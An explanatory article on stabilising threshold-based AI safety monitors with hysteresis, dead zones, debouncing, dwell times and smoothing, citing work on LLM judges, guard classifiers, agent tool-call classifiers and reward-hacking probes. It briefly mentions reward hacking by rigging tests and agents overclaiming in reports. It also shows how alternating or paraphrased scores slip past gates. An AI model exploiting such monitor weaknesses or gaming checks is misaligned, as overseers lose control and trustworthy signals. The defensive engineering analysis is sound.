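# Hysteresis, dead zones and debouncing for AI monitors that act on a threshold

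## Why does a monitor with a threshold switch back and forth?

In AI safety, a monitor is a program that scores an AI system's inputs, outputs, internal activity or actions while the system runs. A gate is the rule that turns the score into an action. When the score crosses a threshold, the gate blocks a reply, switches the user to another model, pauses an agent or changes a training penalty. Scores are noisy, so a score near the threshold can turn the action on and off repeatedly, which engineers call chattering. Thermostats, pressure alarms and push-buttons have the same problem, and control engineering has standard remedies for it. Hysteresis uses one threshold to start an action and a different one to end it. A dead zone is a range in which a controller doesn't change its setting. Debouncing means waiting for several readings before acting. These remedies usually add delay, and with an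 AI monitor the harm may continue during that delay.

### From score to action

A monitor's decision depends on the threshold as well as the score. *FlexGuard* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a moderation model to rate the risk of a prompt or reply from 0 to 100, and suggests thresholds of 20, 40 and 60 for strict, moderate and loose enforcement. A reply that scores 50 therefore counts as unsafe on a strict or moderate platform but acceptable on a loose one.

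Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, runs text classifiers on every request to its Fable models. They cover offensive cybersecurity, much of biology and a narrow set of AI-development tasks. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, when a classifier flags a request, the system usually re-runs it on a less capable Opus model, and the conversation stays on Opus until the user switches back. The classifiers also read memory, search results and files, so text the user never typed can trigger the switch.

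With agents, the monitor usually scores actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a classifier that checks each tool call, meaning each command or edit the company's programming agent is about to carry out. The classifier blocks calls that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, approval returns to the user.

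Monitors can also act during training, including reinforcement learning, where a model makes many attempts at a task and earns a reward for the good ones. Reward hacking means getting the reward by a trick, such as rigging the tests, without solving the task. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), one monitor is a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity. The researchers set its threshold so that it wrongly flags 5% of the harmless examples in its validation data, and they subtract a penalty from flagged attempts as large as the reward for a correct answer. A correct attempt therefore loses its whole reward for correctness if it scores just above the threshold, but keeps it if it scores just below. They also tried a penalty proportional to the score, which avoids this sudden jump.

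### Six scores around 0.80

Take a gate that blocks whenever the score reaches 0.80, and give it six readings in a row:

| Reading | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Gate | off | on | off | on | off | on |

The gate changes state five times, the most that six readings allow, even though the scores span only 0.06 and average exactly 0.80. The monitored system may have barely changed.

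A gate chatters more often when the underlying score is close to the threshold relative to the size of the noise. Suppose the underlying score stays fixed and each reading adds an independent error. If a reading lands above the threshold with probability *p*, two consecutive readings fall on opposite sides with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). If the underlying score is right on the threshold, *p* is one half and the gate changes state every second reading on average. If the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.02, roughly the spread in the table, the gate changes state about once in 22 readings at an underlying score of 0.76 and about once in 370 at 0.74. A test made only of clear cases can therefore miss frequent chatter on borderline ones.

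Errors in successive scores are rarely independent, because the scores are based on mostly the same text. An error in one score tends to persist into the next, so the monitor switches less often than it would with independent errors, but it stays in the wrong state longer each time.

### Where the noise comes from

Some of the movement comes from changes in the text. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so a monitor that scores the reply as it grows reads a slightly different text at every step. A sentence about mixing two chemicals may look like an instruction until the next clause turns it into a warning. Added material has a similar effect. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) defines a flip rate as the share of inputs whose safety label changes when retrieved documents are added to the same query. Such a flip may correct an earlier mistake, so not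 all of this movement should be treated as noise.

Many monitors are language models prompted to act as judges. These models normally pick each word at random from a weighted list, so the same judge can give different verdicts on the same text. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two OpenAI models compare pairs of answers to 29 questions, 50 times per pair. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts went against the judge's own majority. That rate was zero for about three in ten questions and above 20% for 28% of them. Yagubyan chose answers of nearly equal quality, which makes this a stress test, and shuffled their order between trials, so position may account for part of the figure.

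Setting a model's temperature to zero makes it always take the most likely word, but this removes only some of the randomness. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that a server processes each request in a batch with other users' requests, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Computer arithmetic rounds at each step, so a different order can give a slightly different total, which occasionally changes a word. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) quotes measured rates of 0.3% to 1.3% of decoding steps.

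In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) re-ran four AI judges ten times each at temperature zero. The main judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, flipped about 5% of its verdicts on two standard benchmarks. On the items where its verdict varied, the rate was about 40%, so roughly one item in eight accounted for all the flips. Claude Haiku 4.5 flipped only 0.13% of its verdicts on one of the benchmarks, and the highest flip rate for any judge was 9.7%. Ayyagari suspects batching and similar server effects but did not isolate the cause.

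Those judges were comparing the quality of answers, which differs from a monitor's job, but safety judgments show a similar range. In *Safer or Luckier?* (2025), GPT-4 Turbo changed 5.7% of its votes on which of two replies was safer when the researchers repeated the run at temperature zero, while one Mistral model changed none. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 was fairly consistent in judging whether agents had honestly reported the gaps in their work. It judged each of 774 runs eight times. All eight verdicts agreed for 91.1% of the runs, and a single verdict differed from the majority about 2.3% of the time. Here too, the disagreement was mostly over a fine distinction, between reports that misled and reports that made an explicit false claim.

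Batching can also change what the monitored model does, though rarely. In *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, Kadadekar (2026) gave small models the same prompts in different batches. After checking the apparent changes in behavior by hand, Kadadekar put the rate of real ones at about 0.16%. Kadadekar then re-ran 55 cases already known to be sensitive. The behavior changed again in 22 of them on the standard server software, and in none on a version whose arithmetic does not depend on the batch. Engineers who control the server can therefore remove this source of noise.

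Rewording is a larger problem, at least for small classifiers. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) tested six open guard models, which output a probability that a reply is safe. One model scored "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" at 0.98 but another polite refusal at 0.41, below the 0.5 threshold for safe. The researchers then paraphrased many replies and counted how often at least one paraphrase changed the label. For replies that originally scored between 0.25 and 0.75, this happened in 24% to 83% of cases, depending on the model. For replies that scored above 0.75, it happened in under 1%. Both results are consistent with a noisy score changing the label when it is near the threshold. But the label also changed in 36% to 75% of cases for replies that scored below 0.25, which the models had confidently called unsafe. Some of these rates are round numbers such as 50% and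 75%, which suggests that few replies scored this low, but they are still a reason not to assume that only scores near the threshold are unstable.

Translating a reply can also change a judge's verdict. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) gave six judges the same replies in six languages. Claude Haiku 4.5's safety verdicts agreed across languages 94% of the time for violence and similar overt harms, but only 80% for a group that included advice in regulated fields such as finance. When Yagubyan reworded the judge's instructions without changing their meaning, the majority verdict changed in a quarter of the cases tested.

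Finally, the developer can shift the boundary by updating the monitor. Anthropic retrained the biology classifier for its Fable 5 model in August 2026, and in its tests, switches to the weaker model on biology requests fell by about 85%, according to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Such an update shifts the boundary once, so it doesn't cause chattering by itself, but it moves some requests that used to be clear cases close to the boundary and others away from it.

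A steady score can still be wrong. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), the small model Qwen 3 8B matched its own majority verdict 98.7% of the time on one benchmark, yet swapping the order of the two answers changed its verdict on 36.7% of the items. Repeating the reading with the answers in the same order would rarely have exposed that error, and no rule that keeps a gate from switching back and forth can correct it.

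### Stopping rules and reversible gates

Whether this kind of noise causes chattering depends on what the gate does after it acts. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) defines its monitor as a stopping rule. The monitor compares each new safety score with a single threshold, raises an alarm the first time the score falls below it, and keeps the alarm on for the rest of the output. A rule like this cannot chatter because it changes state at most once.

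On the six-score trace, a stopping rule with its threshold at 0.80 acts at the second reading, 0.81, and the four later scores make no difference. The reply is lost even if 0.81 was a stray value. Schirmer and colleagues address this through calibration, counting a false alarm whenever a safe output crosses the threshold at any step and choosing the threshold to keep the share of such outputs below a set limit. The threshold has to account for output length, because each additional check could produce a stray crossing.

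A reversible gate recomputes its state at each reading, and it can start for no good reason or stop too early. If the system in the trace was doing something harmful throughout, the gate was open for three of the six readings. Raising the threshold would reduce the false starts but make the early releases worse. A reversible gate therefore needs both protection against false triggering and a rule for returning to normal, while a stopping rule needs only the protection.

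Products use both approaches. Claude Code's classifier makes a new decision on each tool call, so it can block one call and allow the next. OpenAI's ChatGPT can switch models for a single message. The switch from Fable to Opus is a latch, a rule that keeps an intervention on until a person or a separate process resets it. A latch can still switch back and forth if it is too easy to reset. Anthropic warns that a user who returns to Fable may trigger the same safeguard again because the flagged request is still in the conversation, and it suggests editing the earlier message first.

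### What the instability costs

The most direct effect of switching is interrupted work. The new model has to process the conversation from the start, and Anthropic gives users a credit to cover that expense. Switching also makes evaluation harder. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organizations could not fully test Claude Fable 5 because its safeguards refused some of their prompts or sent them to Claude Opus 4.8. A benchmark score that includes rerouted prompts partly measures another model. These safeguards were acting on single prompts rather than chattering, but a gate that chatters causes the same problems at every switch.

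Users also get unequal treatment, since two people with the same question may get answers from different models because one phrased it differently or asked a week later. The boundary can move against users too. In June 2026, two months before the biology update, an Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives while the company adapted its classifiers to new threats.

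The third problem affects the people who answer the alarms. After enough requests for permission, they stop paying close attention to what they approve, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of such prompts. To find out how many they read, the company commissioned a study of 1,053 paid testers and inserted one plainly dangerous command into each session. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands overall, but the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, regardless of session length.

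Anthropic published these figures to justify making the classifier the default. The testers were not working on their own projects, where they might have taken more care, and the prompts were ordinary permission requests, not alarms from a chattering gate. Still, the decline within a session is what we would expect if needless requests use up attention, and a chattering gate produces needless requests quickly. Users are not careless about everything, since they reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval.

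## How do hysteresis, dead zones and debouncing steady a decision?

The best-known fix for a chattering switch is the Schmitt trigger, an electronic circuit that turns on at one voltage and off at a lower one. Otto Schmitt invented it in the 1930s while a graduate student at Washington University in St. Louis, after studying how squid nerves carry impulses. A nerve fires when its input rises past one level and stops when the input falls past another, which keeps electrical noise from setting it off repeatedly. The Bakken Museum's *Schmitt Trigger* describes the 1937 prototype, first called a "nerve computer".

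The circuit uses positive feedback, adding a small part of the output back to the input. Once the output goes high, the feedback raises the input, which has the same effect as lowering the threshold. The input must then fall well below the original switching point before the output goes low again. Texas Instruments' *Comparators what's all the chatter* (2013) likens this to the spring in a toggle switch, which snaps the lever across so that the contacts can't chatter midway. It also warns that a circuit can cause its own chatter, because each change of output may send noise back to the input. Some AI gates have a similar loop, because after a gate swaps models, the replacement model writes the text that the monitor scores next.

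### Two thresholds

In software, hysteresis needs only a stored record of whether the gate is on. At each reading:

1. If the gate is off and the score is at or above the raise threshold, turn it on.
2. If the gate is on and the score is at or below the clear threshold, turn it off.
3. Otherwise, leave it as it is.

The word "hysteresis" comes from the Greek for lagging behind, according to Analog Devices' *Adding Extra Hysteresis to Comparators* (2005). With a raise threshold of 0.80 and a clear threshold of 0.70, a score of 0.75 leaves the gate as it was, on or off. Similarly, a home thermostat runs the furnace until the room is slightly warmer than the set temperature, then keeps it off until the room is slightly cooler.

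On the six-score trace (0.78, 0.81, 0.79, 0.82, 0.77, 0.83), this gate changes state once instead of five times. It turns on at the second reading and stays on because no later score comes near 0.70. But it still turns on at the first high reading, even if that reading is a stray, and a false start lasts longer than it would with a single threshold. Control Global's *How to reduce alarm chatter* (2016) points out that with industrial alarms, the operator gets no new signal if a real problem begins while a false alarm is still active.

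For this reason engineers limit the width of the gap. A 1952 patent by Maynard Hecht, *Electronic trigger circuit*, calls the gap "backlash" and describes its small size as an advantage. One of Hecht's circuits had a gap of about 0.07 volts and an improved version had a gap of about 0.02 volts, so they could respond to smaller changes in the input.

### How wide must the gap be?

A short calculation gives the minimum. Suppose each score equals a true value plus an error of at most *e* in either direction. Let *R* be the raise threshold, *C* the clear threshold, and *D* = *R* − *C* the deadband between them.

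When the gate turns on, the score is at least *R*, so the true value is at least *R* − *e*. When it later turns off, the score is at most *C*, so the true value is at most *C* + *e*. Between the two moments the true value must therefore have fallen by at least

(*R* − *e*) − (*C* + *e*) = *D* − 2*e*.

If the deadband is wider than 2*e*, where *e* is the maximum error, noise alone can never reverse the gate. With a deadband of 0.10 and errors of at most 0.03, the true value has to move by at least 0.04 before the gate can reverse.

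A deadband *D* of 2*e* or less does not give this guarantee, because a constant true value halfway between the thresholds can produce scores that reach both. On the six-score trace, raising the clear threshold to 0.78 narrows the deadband to 0.02, and the gate turns on at the second reading, off at the fifth and on again at the sixth.

The calculation also gives an upper limit on the total number of changes. After the first change, the true value must move by at least *D* − 2*e* before each further one. If *D* − 2*e* is 0.04 and the true value's rises and falls over a session add up to 0.40, the gate can change state at most eleven times.

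In practice, 2*e* is the spread between the highest and lowest scores that the same behavior can produce. A developer can estimate it by scoring the same material repeatedly, with harmless changes of wording if those occur in use. A constant bias doesn't widen the spread, so it doesn't weaken the guarantee, but it can keep the gate steadily in the wrong state.

A deadband can also be too wide. Control Global describes a flow alarm on an instrument with a range of 100,000 units. The alarm starts at 69,000 and has a deadband of 2% of the range, or 2,000 units, so it clears only below 67,000. The flow normally runs at 68,000, so once the alarm has started, it stays on even after the flow returns to normal. An AI gate that clears at 0.70 would have the same fault in a long technical conversation whose harmless parts score 0.72.

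The monitor is sure to clear at the first normal reading only if the clear threshold is at least *e* above the normal true value. The deadband must also be wider than 2*e*. Together, these conditions put the raise threshold more than 3*e* above normal. If the monitor can't separate normal from harmful behavior by that much, no choice of clear threshold provides both guarantees.

All of this assumes that errors have a maximum size. Normally distributed errors don't, so the guarantee holds only with some probability. If the true value is exactly 0.80, the clear threshold is 0.70 and the errors have a standard deviation of 0.02, about one reading in 3.5 million will be low enough to clear the gate by mistake. With a standard deviation of 0.05, about one in 44 will. For circuits, Cadence's *The use of hysteresis with comparators and how it affects functionality* (2020) similarly recommends making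 the gap wide enough to reject the noise in the application.

A deadband sized for normally distributed variation in scores may be too narrow for a language-model monitor. Some of Pinneri and Louizos's paraphrases moved a score from below 0.25 past the 0.5 threshold, and absorbing a shift that large requires a deadband wider than a quarter of the scale.

### Dead zones

A dead zone suits a controller that adjusts a setting by degrees, such as the size of a penalty, instead of turning something on or off. The rule is:

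1. Subtract the target from the reading to get the error.
2. If the error is within the dead zone, leave the setting alone.
3. Otherwise, adjust the setting as usual.

Suppose a controller aims for a score of 0.80 and moves a setting in proportion to the error. The six scores would produce six adjustments, three in each direction, that cancel out exactly. With a dead zone of 0.04 on either side of the target, the controller would make no adjustments.

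Constant small adjustments can do harm as well as waste effort. Adaptive controllers tune their own parameters while they run, using the error, which is the difference between the system's behavior and a model's. An outside disturbance causes error even when the parameters are right, so the controller keeps tuning in response to noise. In *Bounded Error Adaptive Control Part II*, Narendra and Peterson (1981) proposed tuning only when the error exceeds the largest effect the disturbance could have, plus a small margin. They proved that, under certain conditions, all the signals in the system then stay within limits.

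In Narendra and Peterson's simulations with no dead zone and no reference signal, the output error shrank toward zero while the error in the parameters grew without limit. Anyone watching only the output would have thought the controller was improving. With a dead zone of 2 or 5 units, the parameters settled at constant values within a finite time, and the smaller zone left a smaller output error. Their formula gave a disturbance bound of 4.87, so a dead zone of 2 was smaller than the theory required, and they note that the calculated sizes tend to be larger than necessary. A sufficiently varied reference signal also kept the parameters bounded.

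The tradeoff is that a dead zone can leave some permanent error. Nothing inside the zone pushes the output toward its target, so Narendra and Peterson could not guarantee that the error would reach zero even if the disturbance disappeared.

Sources define "dead band" differently. Electropedia's *dead band* (2013), from the international electrical vocabulary, uses it as a synonym for "dead zone", a range of inputs that produces no measurable change in output. Don, writing for the International Society of Automation, defines it in terms of a reversal of direction and adds that rising and falling signals follow separate paths, which is hysteresis. The difference matters in code because a dead-zone rule makes the same adjustment for a given error every time, while a gate with a deadband in Don's sense needs its previous state as an input.

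### Waiting for more readings

Debouncing is named for the way the metal contacts in a push-button bounce when they meet, which can make one press look like several. Ganssle (2004) recorded the bouncing of a number of switches in *A Guide to Debouncing*. It lasted about 1.6 milliseconds on average and 6.2 at most, according to EEJournal, whose writer now waits 20 milliseconds to be safe.

The usual software remedy is a counter. For a monitor that should turn on only after *n* consecutive high readings, an on-delay works like this:

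1. If the score is at or above the raise threshold, add one to the counter. If not, set the counter back to zero.
2. When the counter reaches *n*, turn the gate on.

Applied EE's *Debouncing in Firmware* uses ten matching readings in its example, and CompuPhase's *Debouncing switches with vertical counters* uses three. Both apply the count to releases as well as presses. A monitor may need different counts for starting and stopping an action, because acting late and stopping too early have different consequences.

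Industrial alarms use the same idea, usually with a delay set in seconds. The OPC Foundation's *OPC 10000-9* (2025), a standard for exchanging alarm data between industrial systems, includes an on-delay setting. In its example, an electric motor normally draws a large current for a moment when it starts, but a high current that lasts is a fault. An on-delay longer than the start-up surge lets the alarm respond only to the fault.

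Buttons are easier to debounce than monitors because a button stops bouncing and leaves a clean signal, while a monitor's score may stay noisy indefinitely. With a two-reading on-delay, the gate never turns on during the six-score trace because no two consecutive scores reach 0.80. If the system was behaving normally, the delay prevented three false activations. If it was doing something harmful whose true score was 0.80, the delay hid it and would keep hiding it for as long as the scores alternated. Control Global lists this as a drawback of on-delays, which can mask real alarms when a noisy process runs close to its limit.

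A more forgiving version counts high readings without requiring them to be consecutive:

1. Record whether each of the last *n* scores was at or above the threshold.
2. Keep the gate on while at least *m* of them were, and off otherwise.

A rule that requires two of the last four readings to exceed the threshold turns the gate on at the fourth reading of the trace and keeps it on. Requiring two of the last three also turns it on at the fourth reading, but then turns it off at the fifth and on again at the sixth, because the count hovers around two. A counting rule can chatter just as a score can. Setting a lower count for turning off than for turning on fixes this, as a lower threshold for clearing does for a score.

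An off-delay works on the other side, keeping an intervention going until the scores have stayed low for a while:

1. Turn the gate on at the first score at or above the threshold.
2. While the gate is on, count consecutive scores below the threshold, and return to zero whenever a score reaches it.
3. When the count reaches *k*, turn the gate off.

A monitor can implement either kind of delay by counting how many of its last *n* readings are high. Requiring all of them to be high creates an on-delay, while requiring only one creates an off-delay of *n* readings.

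Control Global gives an example of an oscillating signal that would set off eleven alarms, which either of the two delays reduces to one. With the off-delay, the operator learns of the problem immediately, but the alarm can stay on indefinitely if the signal never stays normal for long enough. The OPC Foundation's standard includes a setting that returns an alarm to its unacknowledged state after it has been on for a set period, as if it had just occurred. An AI service could use a similar timer to bring a long-running restriction back to a reviewer's attention.

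### Minimum time in a state

A gate can also limit switching directly, whatever the score does:

1. When the gate changes state, start a timer.
2. Until the timer runs out, keep the current state.
3. After that, use the current score to decide whether to change.

Control theorists call the waiting period a dwell time. The term comes from the study of systems that switch between several controllers. Some patterns of fast switching can make such a system diverge, even when each controller is stable, meaning that the system settles down if it uses only that controller.

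*Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time* (Hespanha and Morse, 1999) explains why slower switching helps. Each controller has an energy-like measure of how far the system is from rest. This measure shrinks exponentially while that controller runs, but a switch brings in a different measure, which may be larger by up to a factor of *μ*. Switching is safe if the measure shrinks by more than a factor of *μ* between switches. If the measure halves every second and *μ* is 4, each controller needs to run for more than two seconds.

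Morse used a fixed dwell time in 1996 and 1997 to design controllers for processes whose properties were only partly known. The main objection, which Hespanha, Liberzon and Morse set out in *Hysteresis-based switching algorithms for supervisory control of uncertain systems* (2003), is that the active controller's performance may become unacceptable before the timer allows a change. In some nonlinear systems, the state can grow to infinity in a finite time.

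The six-score trace shows a mild version of the problem. With a minimum of three readings, the gate turns on at the second reading and off at the fifth. It then has to stay off at the sixth, which is the highest score. A safety gate can avoid this by applying the minimum only to the "on" state, so it can always intervene at once.

A looser rule allows occasional quick changes but limits the long-run rate. In Hespanha and Morse's version, the number of switches in any period of length *T* is at most *N*₀ + *T*/*τ*. Here *τ* is the average dwell time and *N*₀, the "chatter bound", is an allowance for bursts. With *N*₀ = 3 and *τ* = 10 minutes, a system can switch up to nine times in an hour. Hespanha and Morse proved that switching among a family of stable linear systems remains stable for any *N*₀ if *τ* is large enough. However, a dwell time that suffices as a fixed minimum may not suffice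 as an average, as a counterexample in Della Rossa and Tanwani's *Converse Lyapunov results for stability of switched systems with average dwell-time* (2025) shows.

Hysteresis is another way to slow the switching. Hespanha and colleagues analyze a scheme in which every candidate controller has a running error signal, and the system changes controllers only when the current one's signal exceeds the lowest by a set percentage. A service that routes requests among several AI models could use the same rule, switching only when another model is better than the current one by a set margin.

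They also derive an upper limit on the number of switches. It applies to signals that only increase, but in this scheme rescaling the signals can make that true without changing any decision. With two controllers, a 50% margin and a tenfold rise in the signals, the limit is 14 switches. With a 10% margin, it is 51. Earlier proofs relied on showing that switching eventually stops. Hespanha and Morse point out that it generally doesn't when there is noise, though hysteresis can still keep it slow on average.

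Most AI gates have no stored energy to settle, so this theory can't be used to set how long they should hold a state. The reason for a minimum time is usually that each switch has drawbacks.

A latch is the extreme case of a minimum on-time. It turns on at the first score at or above the raise threshold and stays on until the reset.

### Smoothing

Smoothing changes the score instead of the switching rule. A moving average adds up the last *k* scores and divides by *k*, and the gate compares the result with its threshold. An exponential moving average needs only one stored number:

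new average = *w* × newest score + (1 − *w*) × old average.

With a weight *w* of 0.5, each new score makes up half of the average, and the influence of every older score halves at each step. Suppose the scores have been 0 for a long time and one reading jumps to 1. The average rises to 0.5, then falls to 0.25 and 0.125, so it doesn't reach a threshold of 0.8. If the scores stay at 1, the average rises to 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875, passing 0.8 on the third reading. After *k* readings at the new level, the average has covered 1 − (1 − *w*)^*k* of the distance from the old level to the new one.

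Averaging halves only the part of the spike above the old average. If the average was already 0.7, a single reading of 1 takes it to 0.85 and turns the gate on. An on-delay of two readings would still block that spike, because it counts readings regardless of their height. But with a threshold of 0.80, it would also block scores that alternate between 1.00 and 0.79, which average close to 0.90. They never reach the threshold twice in a row.

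If the errors are independent, averaging *k* scores divides their standard deviation by the square root of *k*. An exponential average that gives the newest score weight *w* multiplies it by √(*w*/(2 − *w*)). At *w* = 0.5 this is about 0.58, the same as for a three-reading moving average. Both averages also take three readings to pass 0.8 after a jump from 0 to 1. The errors in successive scores of a growing reply are rarely independent, so averaging usually reduces them by less than these formulas give.

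Smoothing makes large errors rarer, but it doesn't improve the worst case. If each error can be as large as *e*, several in a row can reach *e* in the same direction, and their average is then *e* too. The deadband must therefore still be wider than 2*e* for its guarantee to hold. The average also lags behind any real change. Control Global says that filtering delays slowly changing signals and has little effect on very noisy ones. It adds that filtering a measurement also affects any other controller that uses it. Engineers can avoid this in an AI system by smoothing a copy of the score and keeping the original for other uses.

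### The same six scores under each rule

The raise threshold is 0.80 throughout, and the gate has been off long enough to switch freely. A moving average uses the scores available until it has three. The exponential average starts at the first score.

| Rule | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single threshold | off | on | off | on | off | on |
| Clear threshold of 0.70 | off | on | on | on | on | on |
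| On-delay, two readings | off | off | off | off | off | off |
| Two of the last four | off | off | off | on | on | on |
| Off-delay, two readings | off | on | on | on | on | on |
| Minimum time, three readings | off | on | on | on | off | off |
| Latch | off | on | on | on | on | on |
| Moving average of three | off | off | off | on | off | on |
| Exponential average, *w* = 0.5 | off | off | off | on | off | on |

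Both averages still chatter, crossing the threshold three times and ending at about 0.81, because the scores center on 0.80 and averaging doesn't move that center. Smoothing helps most when the true value is some distance from the threshold.

The clear threshold, the off-delay and the latch give identical results here, but they differ once the scores fall. If the next readings are all 0.75, the off-delay ends the intervention at the second one, while the other two rules keep it on. If they are all 0.60, the clear threshold ends it at the first reading, the off-delay again ends it at the second, and the latch keeps it on. This is because a clear threshold ends an intervention only when the score is well below the danger level, while an off-delay requires only that the score stay below that level for long enough.

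Those three rules make no difference to a monitor that stops a reply permanently. Only an on-delay, a count of recent high readings or smoothing can keep one stray score from ending the reply. A reversible gate can combine methods from both groups. For example, it might turn on when two of the last four scores reach 0.80 and turn off only after three consecutive scores at or below 0.70. On the six-score trace, that gate turns on at the fourth reading and stays on.

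## How much delay does each method add?

Six scores can show how a rule works, but they are too few to measure how often it goes wrong or how late it acts on average. *Computing Detection Delays in Industrial Alarm Systems* (Adnan, Izadi and Chen, 2011) calculates both for industrial plant alarms, which act on a sensor reading instead of a monitor's score. Its model of a gate with separate raise and clear thresholds requires only four probabilities.

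### A gate with two states

The gate is either on or off, and its next state depends only on its present state and the next score. Mathematicians call this a two-state Markov chain. While the system behaves safely, let

- *p*₁ be the probability that a score reaches the raise threshold, and
- *p*₂ the probability that a score is at or below the clear threshold.

While the system is doing something harmful, let

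- *q*₂ be the probability that a score reaches the raise threshold, and
- *q*₁ the probability that a score is at or below the clear threshold.

With a single threshold, *p*₁ + *p*₂ = 1 and *q*₁ + *q*₂ = 1. A deadband makes both sums less than 1, because some scores fall between the thresholds and leave the monitor's state unchanged.

Let *F* be the false-alarm rate, here the share of safe readings at which the gate is on. Over a long safe period the gate must turn on as often as it turns off. It turns on at a fraction (1 − *F*)*p*₁ of the readings and off at a fraction *Fp*₂. Setting the two equal gives

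*F* = *p*₁ / (*p*₁ + *p*₂).

The same argument for harmful readings gives a missed-alarm rate of *q*₁ / (*q*₁ + *q*₂).

The delay is the number of harmful readings that pass before the one that turns the gate on. A gate that reacts to the first harmful reading has a delay of zero. If the gate is off when the harm begins, each harmful reading turns it on with probability *q*₂, so the average delay is (1 − *q*₂) / *q*₂.

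Adnan and colleagues also allow for a gate that a false alarm has already turned on. Just before the harm begins, the gate is off with probability *p*₂ / (*p*₁ + *p*₂), and the first harmful reading leaves it off with probability 1 − *q*₂. Otherwise the gate is on, and the first harmful reading turns it off with probability *q*₁. A gate that is off after that reading needs another 1/*q*₂ readings on average. The expected delay is therefore

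[*p*₂(1 − *q*₂) + *p*₁*q*₁] / [*q*₂(*p*₁ + *p*₂)].

This average counts the delay as zero when the gate is already on by mistake, so a design with many false alarms looks faster than it is. For all the delays below, the gate starts off.

The model assumes that each score is independent of the one before, and that the developer knows how safe and harmful scores are distributed.

### Moving one threshold at a time

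Suppose safe scores have a mean of 0 and harmful scores a mean of 2, and both are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. A single threshold at 1 misclassifies 15.9% of each kind. In the table, the raise threshold stays at 1 and only the clear threshold is lowered.

| Clear threshold | 1 | 0 | −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean delay in turning on, in readings | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Mean delay in turning off once the harm stops | 0.19 | 1.0 | 5.3 |
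| False-alarm rate | 15.9% | 24.1% | 50.0% |
| Missed-alarm rate | 15.9% | 2.6% | 0.16% |
| False activations per 100 safe readings | 13.3 | 12.0 | 7.9 |

Lowering the clear threshold slows the gate's return to normal. It doesn't slow the response to harm, because *q*₂ depends only on the raise threshold. False activations become rarer but last longer, averaging 6.3 readings instead of 1.2, and the gate is on for half of all safe time. But it almost never turns off while the harm continues.

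Adnan (2013), in *Performance Assessment and Systematic Design of Industrial Alarm Systems*, found the same pattern using the full formula. Wider deadbands did not lengthen the expected delay, and at low raise thresholds they shortened it because the gate was more often already on.

Moving the raise threshold up adds delay and increases missed alarms, but reduces false alarms. With the clear threshold at 1, a raise threshold of 2 gives a mean delay of 1.0 reading, a false-alarm rate of 2.6% and a missed-alarm rate of 24.1%. A raise threshold of 3 gives a mean delay of 5.3 readings, a false-alarm rate of 0.16% and a missed-alarm rate of 50%. Each further step up adds more delay than the last because fewer harmful scores get that high. In one of Adnan's examples, where the harmful scores were more spread out, moving the threshold from 3 to 5 lengthened the delay from about 2 readings to about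 14.

If the developer moves the thresholds apart by equal amounts, to a raise threshold of 2 and a clear threshold of 0, both error rates are 4.4% and the mean delay is 1.0 reading. So adding a deadband can affect safety quite differently depending on which threshold the developer moves.

### How much chatter does a deadband remove?

In the same model, the gate is off for a share *p*₂ / (*p*₁ + *p*₂) of the readings and turns on with probability *p*₁ at each of those, so it averages *p*₁*p*₂ / (*p*₁ + *p*₂) activations per reading.

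Suppose the true score sits exactly on the raise threshold and the errors are independent and normally distributed. Without a deadband, the gate turns on about 25 times in 100 readings. A deadband of one standard deviation reduces this to 12, and a deadband of two standard deviations reduces it to about 2.

Much of this gain comes from the gate staying on. With the wider deadband, it is on for 96% of the readings, up from 50% without a deadband. That is the right outcome if a score at the raise threshold indicates a real problem, but otherwise it replaces a flickering false alarm with a steady one.

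A monitor chatters more when the true score is midway between the two thresholds than when it is on the raise threshold. At the midpoint, it activates about 15 times per 100 readings with a deadband of one standard deviation and about 8 times with a deadband of two. A developer who wants to limit switching at any true score should therefore choose the deadband based on the midpoint rate. A deadband of six standard deviations reduces that rate to about one activation in 1,500 readings, but few monitors separate safe and harmful behavior widely enough to leave room for it.

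### Waiting for several readings

An on-delay adds delay even when the threshold stays where it was. Return to the single threshold at 1, and require *n* consecutive high readings to turn the gate on and *n* consecutive low ones to turn it off. Wang and Chen (2014), in *Online reduction of chattering alarms due to random noise and oscillation*, give short formulas for this case. Let

*a* = *p*₁^(*n* − 1) × (1 − *p*₂^*n*) and *b* = *p*₂^(*n* − 1) × (1 − *p*₁^*n*).

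The false-alarm rate is then *a* / (*a* + *b*), and the mean delay is

(1 − *q*₂^*n*) / (*q*₁ × *q*₂^*n*) − 1.

The final −1 is there because Wang and Chen count the first harmful reading as part of the delay. In this example the missed-alarm rate equals the false-alarm rate, because the threshold is halfway between the two means.

| Readings required, *n* | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False-alarm and missed-alarm rates, per reading | 15.9% | 5.3% | 1.4% | 0.33% |
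| Mean delay, in readings | 0.19 | 1.60 | 3.28 | 5.28 |

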